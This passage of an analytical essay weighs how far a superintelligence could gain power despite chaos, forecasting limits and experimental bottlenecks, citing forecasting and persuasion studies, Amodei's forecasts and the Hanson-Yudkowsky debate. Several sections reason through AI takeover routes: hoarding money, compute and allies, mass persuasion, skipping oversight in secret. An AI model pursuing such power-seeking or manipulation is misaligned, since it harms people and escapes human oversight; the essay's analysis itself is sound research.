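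Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important parts of human behaviour impossible to predict. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but don't always. Researchers still don't know whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. If Heninger and Johnson are right, a machine would find it harder to control a person precisely and for a long time, because it couldn't tell how the person would respond to each thing it said.

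The research group AI Impacts concludes in an essay that chaos leaves little room to improve certain kinds of prediction. No one has yet shown that those predictions matter for gaining power.

One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* objected that the essay confuses the claim that a superintelligence couldn't know everything with the claim that it couldn't be much better than people. He imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking at 100 times normal speed. It still couldn't forecast next year's weather, but it would be far more capable than humanity. That seems right, because showing that a machine wouldn't be omniscient or omnipotent doesn't show that it would be weak.

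### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman made a more direct argument about power in 2022. They say that small differences in companies and countries can have large effects later, though not that these systems are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Forecasting the near future takes little skill. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill, data and computing power, and having more of them noticeably improves the forecast. But beyond some horizon, no one can do better than a rule of thumb, such as assuming that next year will be about average. A superintelligence would have no advantage over a person there, because both would give the same answer.

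They find similar advice in the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments. Tetlock tells forecasters to concentrate on questions of intermediate difficulty, where effort improves their predictions, and not to waste time on questions that are very easy or almost impossible to predict.

Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company may not learn for years whether its strategy was good. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a much larger advantage over human engineers than over human chief executives. They think the Swedish scores, in which doctors did better than company heads, fit this pattern.

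To illustrate the difference, they imagine two ways a company could use a very capable AI. In the first, the AI advises the managers. It simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some of its own, but it has to explain how each suggestion would improve something people can measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The managers decide whether to do it, and can see whether their market share goes up.

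In the other version, the AI is the chief executive and chooses the whole strategy. The individual steps might not improve anything the board can measure, and there might be no short explanation of why the strategy is good. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess engine that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The only full justification for the sacrifice is an enormous tree of moves. The company would have to trust the AI blindly and follow the strategy to the end, since stopping halfway would bring no benefit.

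Barak and Edelman think AI advisers could well be useful, but see little or no evidence that the chief executive's intricate strategies would work. Suppose, for example, that a plan works only if the planner correctly predicts how customers, rivals and governments will react at each of 20 steps. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has a 12% chance of success. A machine that made half as many mistakes would raise this only to 36%.

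They also expect machines to have trouble learning such strategies. Suppose an AI in training gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end. The share of attempts that reach the reward is then

(1 − *q*)^*H*

If *q* is 5%, about 36% of attempts succeed when *H* is 20, but only about one in 28,000 when *H* is 200. AlphaZero could play an enormous number of games of chess and return to any position to try another move, but a company cannot go back in time to try another strategy. This objection was stronger in 2022, when training by trial and error had worked mostly in games. METR's measurements show that AI systems have since learned to complete much longer tasks, but those tasks take hours, not years, and somebody can check at the end whether the AI succeeded.

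### Objections to the thought experiment

A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay disputes their division of jobs, arguing that scientists often work towards distant goals while many companies think mainly about the next quarter. The reader's example is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before anyone knew whether his approach would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof. The reader is right that job titles are a poor guide to how far ahead people plan. But mathematics is not chaotic. A lemma proved this year will still be true in ten years, so a long plan in mathematics can succeed where an equally long plan in politics would fail.

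Another reader asked how the human chief executive would keep up. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, might read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, and other people would have decided what to include in them. An AI could read the company's raw data directly, which the reader estimated at about 30 million times as much. Bezos would miss patterns that the AI can detect if he made the decisions himself, but if he left the analysis to AI advisers and approved whatever they recommended, the company would effectively have an AI chief executive.

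This is a serious problem for the thought experiment, because an adviser is safer than a chief executive only if people can judge its advice. Barak and Edelman expect an AI's advantage to be "much more muted, if any" in running a company than in engineering, but they don't say it would be bad at the job. An AI executive could be better than Bezos by spotting more patterns in this month's sales, even if it couldn't see ten years ahead.

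A third reader thought the argument misapplied chaos theory, because weather varies around a stable average while technology and the economy have grown for a long time, and a long-term planner can exploit that growth. Others pointed out that some distant events are easy to predict, such as the death of the sun in seven or eight billion years. Barak answered that a simple rule is usually the best way to predict a trend, and that whatever the rule misses is mostly noise. This is a good answer for someone who only observes trends, but people also create them. An agent that invents a much cheaper battery knows something about the future of cars that nobody could learn from past sales.

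### Steering without a long forecast

A driver can get from London to Edinburgh without predicting every movement of the steering wheel, because she watches the road and corrects the car as she goes. Several readers of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made this reply to the argument from chaos. One wrote that people cope with the weather by being ready for whatever comes, and that good pinball players keep the ball where their flippers can reach it.

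If errors double every two days, an agent that corrects its course daily only faces errors that have grown by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, since the last correction. This is true whether the plan lasts a month or a century. The prediction horizon limits how far ahead an agent can plan without new observations, but the agent can keep pursuing a goal beyond that horizon by observing and correcting as it goes.

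Chaos can even make steering easier, because a small push can have a large effect. NASA engineers used small, carefully timed manoeuvres and the moon's gravity to send ISEE-3, an old spacecraft with little fuel left, past a comet in 1985. But they knew the spacecraft's position and the laws governing its motion very precisely, and no one was trying to stop them.

Human opponents would be harder to steer. One reader observed that people who react quickly could undo a cleverer agent's pushes. They could also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a footballer tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot left or right, a superintelligent goalkeeper who has to dive before the kick will guess wrong half the time. The same reader noted that a machine would need to stay in contact with people to keep influencing them, because its effect on a chaotic system soon gets lost in the noise. Somebody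 who suspected manipulation could spend a while in the countryside without a phone.

An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on a particular future. Money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any situation, so a machine that can't foresee what will happen has a good reason to collect them and decide later how to use them. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to avoid elaborate plots, but not to avoid seeking power. Barak and Edelman could answer that human organisations would use AI to gather resources for the same reason, and that a machine would struggle to hide its growing wealth.

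### When a small edge is enough

A machine that could predict events only slightly further ahead than its rivals might still beat them. Suppose one forecaster can predict ten days ahead and another twelve. Their forecasts are equally good five days ahead and equally bad twenty days ahead, so most comparisons would show no difference. But the second forecaster has an advantage on the eleventh and twelfth days, and a single day can sometimes be very important.

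In June 1944, for example, Allied meteorologists spotted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and General Eisenhower launched the invasion of Normandy on 6 June. German forecasters, who had far fewer observations from the Atlantic, expected the bad weather to continue. Field Marshal Rommel, who commanded the defence of the coast, had gone home for his wife's birthday. A day or two of extra foresight helped the Allies greatly, but it came from better data rather than greater intelligence, and it was useful only because they had thousands of ships ready to sail.

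A tiny advantage can also add up if an agent can use it many times. A trader who is right about 51% of even bets would expect to win 5,100 and lose 4,900 out of 10,000. If the bets are independent, she has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead, though her advantage wouldn't be noticeable over ten bets. This seems a good reason to think that a machine could become rich without predicting far into the future, at least until other traders with similar machines removed the opportunity. It is a weaker reason to expect a successful takeover, because a machine that openly tried and failed probably wouldn't get to try thousands more times.

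### Can AI forecast better than people?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor turned this dispute into testable predictions. They say that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They say this applies particularly to teams of humans, especially those with "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". To refute these predictions, an AI must beat trained people by more than a trivial margin. Beating a team equipped with software would be stronger evidence.

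Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Even an ideal forecaster can't reach zero if the events are partly random. For events with a true chance of 10%, the best possible average is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If trained people are already close to this floor, no machine can beat them by much. Nobody knows where the floor is for real elections and wars, because each of them happens only once.

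The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of how well AI models and people predict future events. In October 2025 it reported average scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (Tetlock's name for people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. Lower scores are better. A straight-line projection had AI catching up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 scores are better evidence of how fast AI was catching up than of its present ability.

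The forecasting site Metaculus has compared teams as well as individuals. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of ten professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the ten best AI systems. This contest was very similar to the one Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to anyone. Participants forecast dozens of events over several months and are scored relative to one another. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. In 2026, an AI system won one of the cups outright.

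This win is the best evidence so far against the first half of the prediction, but it doesn't quite refute it. The field includes many amateurs and some excellent forecasters, all competing as individuals, and the questions cover more than geopolitics. Entrants also do better if they update their forecasts whenever the news changes, which is easier for a machine because it can run around the clock. Luck also affects the result of a single season. If 20 entrants were equally good and five of them were AI systems, an AI would win a quarter of the cups on average without being better than the best people. Several wins in a row, or a clear victory over a professional team on geopolitical questions, would be much stronger evidence.

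Tournament results are also a poor measure of how well forecasters predict very rare events. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting surprises such as political revolutions. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of a revolution each year. Someone who always answers 1% gets an average Brier score of 0.0099, where 0 is perfect, so better foresight could barely improve the score. An AI could therefore win a tournament without being any better than people at foreseeing revolutions, although foreseeing one could matter more to a government than all the other answers together.

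### Can AI persuade better than people?

The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These opponents were trained, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful by any ordinary standard. But it is doubtful whether the people persuaded acted "against their own self-interest". Changing one's mind in a debate doesn't usually harm one's interests, so the victory over the debaters doesn't meet the prediction as worded. The donations come closer, because the donors gave up their own money. But many people are glad to give to a good cause, and someone who has been reminded of a charity she likes hasn't obviously acted against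 her interests. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably ask for a test in which people do something that they would regret if they understood it.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, reports an experiment that is nearer to such a test. Quiz takers earned money for each correct answer, while a persuader tried to talk them into either a right or a wrong one. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers earned less money.

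These people did act against their own interests, although they didn't know it and the sums were small. However, the human persuaders in Schoenegger and colleagues' study were ordinary participants who could earn a bonus, not trained professionals. Hackenburg and colleagues did test experts, but in a case where people's self-interest is debatable. Although neither result meets every condition in the prediction, together they make the prediction look likely to fail. It would be surprising if professional canvassers were much better than AI at persuading people to give wrong quiz answers.

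Persuasion by AI can also last for months. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. But the AI was arguing for the truth, and belief in false claims might not last as well once people have had time to check them.

An AI doesn't seem to need a detailed model of each person to persuade them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Fitting the message to the individual made only a small difference. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts and evidence, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

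An AI could still manipulate people in large numbers even if chaos in the brain made each person unpredictable. Suppose it phones a million people and each has a 9% chance of agreeing to what it asks. The AI can't tell which of them will agree, but the total will probably be within 600 of 90,000. That is enough to win a close election or raise a great deal of money. Unpredictability gives much better protection when the AI needs one particular person, such as the only engineer who can unlock its computer, because it can't move on to somebody else.

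## Experiments, factories and other limits on speed

A machine can persuade people just by thinking and talking. To cure a disease or build a fleet of robots, it also needs laboratories, materials and people's permission, and more thinking does not automatically get it these any sooner. Researchers who expect slow change think such bottlenecks are everywhere, while those who expect fast change think a superintelligence would find ways around most of them.

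### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, discussed this problem at length in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He borrowed the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra benefit from adding one more of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves very little. Amodei proposed asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

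He listed five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them much better than people already do.
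- People set limits through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws allow no exceptions. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to loosen most of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics. A clever system might use cells in a dish to learn things that now require experiments on live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. He therefore rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

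His forecast is about what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guessed that such a system could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often as people do, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

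Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

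The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Reading DNA became far cheaper during those 25 years, and biologists worked out what the system does by comparing it with large collections of viral DNA that didn't exist in the 1980s. A genius in 1987 might have guessed the answer but would have had trouble checking it.

A commenter on *Machines of Loving Grace* on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it might surpass them by far more. Amodei had partly answered this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit the speed of progress. Whether he is right depends on how much of the work is thinking.

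### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Computer engineers have a formula for this. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only those parts of a program that can use them. If a fraction *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole process runs *S* times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes ten years, with nine spent on thinking and one on experiments. If a machine thinks 100 times faster, the nine years shrink to about 33 days. The whole project then takes almost 1.1 years, which is about 9 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the experiments would still take a year, so the project could never go more than 10 times faster.

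| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

In the middle row, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed makes the project five times as fast, but the third makes hardly any difference. At that point, a machine that cut the experiments from a year to five weeks would gain far more than one that thought a million times faster. Bostrom's millionfold speed advantage would therefore help very little in a field where half the time is spent waiting.

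The same formula gives a rough check on Amodei's forecast. AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work to make biology ten times faster, and at least 99% to get a century of progress in one year. Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could achieve the hundredfold speedup, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

But Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, not how many projects can run at once. A hundred laboratories can do a hundred year-long experiments in a year. Amodei relies on this, since he thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries don't depend on one another. Extra laboratories are less useful when discoveries do depend on one another. If a cure needs 15 experiments in a row and each takes a year, it will take 15 years however many laboratories are available.

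The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but a superintelligence might be most useful for changing it. It could skip an experiment whose result it can already predict, or design one experiment that replaces five. Researchers who disagree about speed largely disagree about how often it could do either.

### Drug trials

Designing a vaccine can take far less time than the rest of the process. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. A superintelligent designer could have saved only those few days. But vaccines usually take many years to reach patients, and this one took less than a year, so people can greatly shorten the rest of the process when they want to. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved such vaccines in about two months.

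Most drugs take far longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European approval process. He warns that without reform, AI would jam the system with new candidates. Suppose a company spends four years finding a drug and eight getting it through trials and approval. If AI found the drug instantly, patients would get it after eight years instead of twelve, so the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast.

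In an interview with Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Asimov Press' reply, objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI raised this to 50%, companies would get five times as many drugs from the same number of trials, but they would still need time to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and see what it does in the body.

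Amodei has a good answer to part of this, which is that a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. Statisticians use a rule of thumb for how many patients each half of a trial needs:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here *d* is the drug's effect, measured in standard deviations. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a very effective one with a *d* of 0.8 needs only 25. A hospital might find 50 patients in weeks, but a company might need years to find 800.

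But a small trial is much worse at finding rare dangers. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, doctors must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Trials of drugs that prevent slow diseases also take a long time, because researchers have to wait for untreated patients to fall ill. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to accept early signs of a drug's effect, such as a change in the blood, and computer predictions of whether it is poisonous. That could save years, but only once scientists have shown that the signs and predictions are reliable.

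Scientists can't yet predict the results of even some simple biology experiments. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, if a researcher puts a gene from a common laboratory plant into a bacterium, nobody can say beforehand whether the bacterium will make a working protein from it. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell" that would answer such questions on a computer, but they first need many measurements from real cells. AI may therefore need data from many experiments before it could speed up biology by making experiments unnecessary.

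Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects laboratories in which AI designs an experiment, robots carry it out around the clock, and the AI uses the results to plan the next one. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week instead of 40 can use its equipment about four times as much. But its cells won't grow any faster, because they already grow overnight when nobody is working.

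### What Amodei has said since

Amodei has continued to make this forecast, with varying degrees of caution. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said he did not expect the great speed-up within two years but that it might happen a decade from now, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic news report *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. In July he told the medical news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, as IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports. He attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around them.

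Amodei's predictions then became bolder. In an August post quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5 to 10 years. In a November video for prospective Anthropic shareholders, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Nine days later, when the shares began trading, he spoke of compressing a century of progress into a decade and added that clinical trials still take time, Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* reports.

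Amodei's forecast in the video goes further than the one in his 2024 essay. In the essay, the 5 to 10 years began only when the country of geniuses arrived, whereas in the video they seem to begin now. He also acknowledged in the essay that some rare cancers might persist and that doctors might be unable to reverse existing Alzheimer's damage. Since he made the video to sell shares, the essay is probably a better guide to what he thinks the evidence supports.

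Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and some doctors called the timeline impossible. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who thinks the slowest part of the process is getting proof from randomised human trials. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said his company had tried about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's experience is good evidence about the AI his company has tried but weaker evidence about a country of geniuses, whereas Ricks's objection would apply to both.

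### How much a falling apple can teach

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate how much evidence a superintelligence would need. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), the stars begin to flicker in a code, sending one bit a second to a version of Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. After a month and a half, people have received a single picture. Another follows ten years later, and then a third, by which time physicists have worked out much of the physics of the universe the pictures come from.

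The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings who apparently run our universe on a computer. People persuade them to provide internet access, read the senders' scientific papers, and trick one of them into mixing the contents of vials to produce tiny machines. The plan takes three days in the senders' world, which is half a billion years for the people in the simulation.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would take the theory seriously, though it might not consider it the most likely one.

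A simple count of bits seems to support him, but it ignores what the bits describe. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so *n* bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2^*n*. The basic equations of physics might take a few thousand bits to write down, while a photograph can contain millions. But most of those millions describe the colour and shape of one particular apple, and they help choose between theories of gravity only if the theories predict different values for them.

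The computational physicist titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* that a webcam video of two falling apples would not show the gravitational attraction between them. Newton's theory says that all masses attract one another, but two 100-gram apples held half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of only about 3 × 10^−12 newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of a slip in dividing by the mass). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. On the video, the apples would fall side by side, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract each other.

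The machine could also explain the fall more simply, by supposing that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To explain it by the attraction of masses, the machine would have to suppose an enormous unseen object below the picture. Henry Cavendish detected the pull between two objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. More video would not have replaced this equipment, because further frames of a falling apple add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

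Yudkowsky could reply that he only claimed the machine would consider general relativity, not believe it, and titotal admits to attacking a stronger claim. But the machine's power depends on whether it could use what it had learned, and it can't build much with one of thousands of theories if it has no way to choose between them.

A real superintelligence would have much more information than one with only a webcam, because it could read everything that scientists have published. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, shows how useful existing data can be. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, and then predicted the structures of more than 200 million others. Its predictions replaced a huge number of experiments, but they depended on the many that people had already done. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story had to read the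 senders' papers and find somebody to mix the vials.

### Nanofactories and robots

The most ambitious forecasts also depend on a much faster way to make things. In the 1980s, Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by placing molecules precisely. Such a factory could build a second factory, the two could build two more, and so on.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. He argued that their "fingers" would be too thick to work in such a small space, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines called ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. Smalley answered that ribosomes work in water and can make only the kinds of material found in living things. In 2006 a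 committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient molecular manufacturing could become.

Ribosomes show that some kinds of molecular manufacturing are possible, but not that a nanofactory could make computers or aircraft. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland think AI might bring nanofactories within a decade. For that to happen, Drexler must be right about what physics allows, and AI must be able to develop them without decades of failed prototypes. People knew from watching birds that heavy things could fly, but it still took them centuries to build an aeroplane.

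Robots could build more robots without relying on any disputed physics. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, describes how AI might first direct human workers, then replace them with robots that build more robots, and perhaps later move on to nanotechnology. A million such robots would become about a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, but only 32 million if doubling took two years.

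This growth depends on the robots making every part themselves. If they had to buy one type of chip from manufacturers who could raise output by only 20% a year, then after ten years those manufacturers could supply only about six times as many robots as at the start. The robots could eventually learn to make the chips too, but a modern chip factory takes years to build and needs some of the most complicated machines in the world.

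Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI software could improve especially quickly because improving it doesn't require new factories. Machines might become far better at thinking long before they had many robots to work with. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this much automated research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. This is about the same tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology, and the same difficulty arises wherever one experiment has to wait for another.

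### Does AI have to wait for its customers?

After a useful machine is built, people still have to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this usually takes decades, and electricity is one of their main examples. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Almost 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first power station and the large gains in productivity.

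Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for real-world feedback also slows the improvement of AI itself. One of their examples is a program from the American company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when independent researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. Developers can't find such failures by thinking harder, and hospitals won't let them experiment freely on patients. Self-driving cars have also improved slowly because companies have to start on easy roads and move to harder ones as the cars prove safe.

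In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that a fast enough actor does not have to wait for everybody else. An AI company can use its own systems for research long before hospitals and law firms have learned to use them, and a government that wants new weapons can order them without waiting for a market. Because the US government was determined to have more aircraft, American factories increased production from fewer than 30,000 in 1941 to about 96,000 in 1944. This was very fast for heavy industry, but still less than a fourfold increase in three years.

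Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), also thinks slow adoption would only delay AI's effects. If old firms are slow to use AI, he expects new ones to help them or drive them out of business. He answers the objection that AI has no body by saying it could take control of existing machines, speed up research on robots, or get people to act for it. People already do a lot of work for others they have never met. He thinks his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

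Both this and Amodei's June 2026 reference to the ["enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world"] are compatible with his earlier remarks on diminishing returns, because curing cancer and seizing power face different limits. When he listed constraints from humans in 2024, he was describing an AI that respects those constraints, and he noted that one with bad aims might not. A drug company must wait for regulators, volunteers and doctors, while somebody building a weapon in secret would skip all three.

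Breaking the law doesn't remove the physical bottlenecks, however. Cells grow no faster in an illegal lab than in a drug company's, and secrecy often slows work down, because it is hard to hide a chip factory or an order for thousands of tons of steel. The arguments for slow adoption are good reasons to expect AI to change hospitals and offices gradually, but much weaker reasons to expect a machine with hostile aims to be slow, especially if it could achieve those aims with software and existing equipment.

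### Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check the answer at once. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems, many of which would take specialists weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared that the problems could no longer be used to tell the best systems apart. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, but the increase is far too large for these revisions to explain.

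Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Amdahl's law can turn these numbers into a rough estimate of the bottleneck. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, then

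1.3 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/2.8)

which gives a *p* of about 0.36. It is as if writing code made up only 36% of the work of releasing a program, with the rest going on deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. The estimate is crude because 180% is the largest increase that the researchers found, and more coding activity may include code that nobody needed.

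Company profits also lag behind the use of AI. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenues above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits are an imperfect measure of usefulness, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

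These results are good evidence that a large improvement in one step doesn't automatically produce an equally large improvement in the final output. They don't show what would happen if AI did the other steps too. In 2026 people still did much of the testing and most of the deciding, so their speed limited the whole process. A system that could plan, test and release a program by itself would raise *p*, and the same formula would allow a much larger gain. Firms may also need time to reorganise, as they did with electric motors, in which case the figures for 2026 are a poor guide to those for 2036.

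More capable AI won't remove every bottleneck in software, though. Downloads may have stayed flat partly because people want only so many new programs, and better coding doesn't give them more time to use them. The number of releases is a better measure of change. If it begins to catch up with coding activity as AI takes over testing and planning, that would be evidence that AI can remove the bottlenecks caused by relying on people for those tasks.

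## One machine against humanity, or many actors in balance

Bottlenecks slow everybody down, so a machine that had to wait years for factories and robots would also give its rivals years to catch up. Some researchers still think one system could pull away from all the others and gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Their argument needs three premises:

1. One project gets ahead of the rest.
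2. Its lead grows faster than rivals can copy what it has learned.
3. It can turn the lead into control of the world.

If any of the three claims is false, neither a single machine nor its owner takes over. People might still lose to many machines acting together, because that would not require any one project to lead.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about such a leap in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden burst of self-improvement.) They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should work on making it friendly. But Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky to put the chance above 10%.

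Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor reading a plan from UberTool, a company whose tools help to improve one another. UberTool would keep its best improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

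Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his loop of improvement was too weak. A better mouse made the team somewhat faster but did not improve the brains that did the inventing, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. Yudkowsky therefore preferred two much older precedents, the first molecule that copied itself and the first human minds. Hanson granted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. But farming and industry spread far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between groups.

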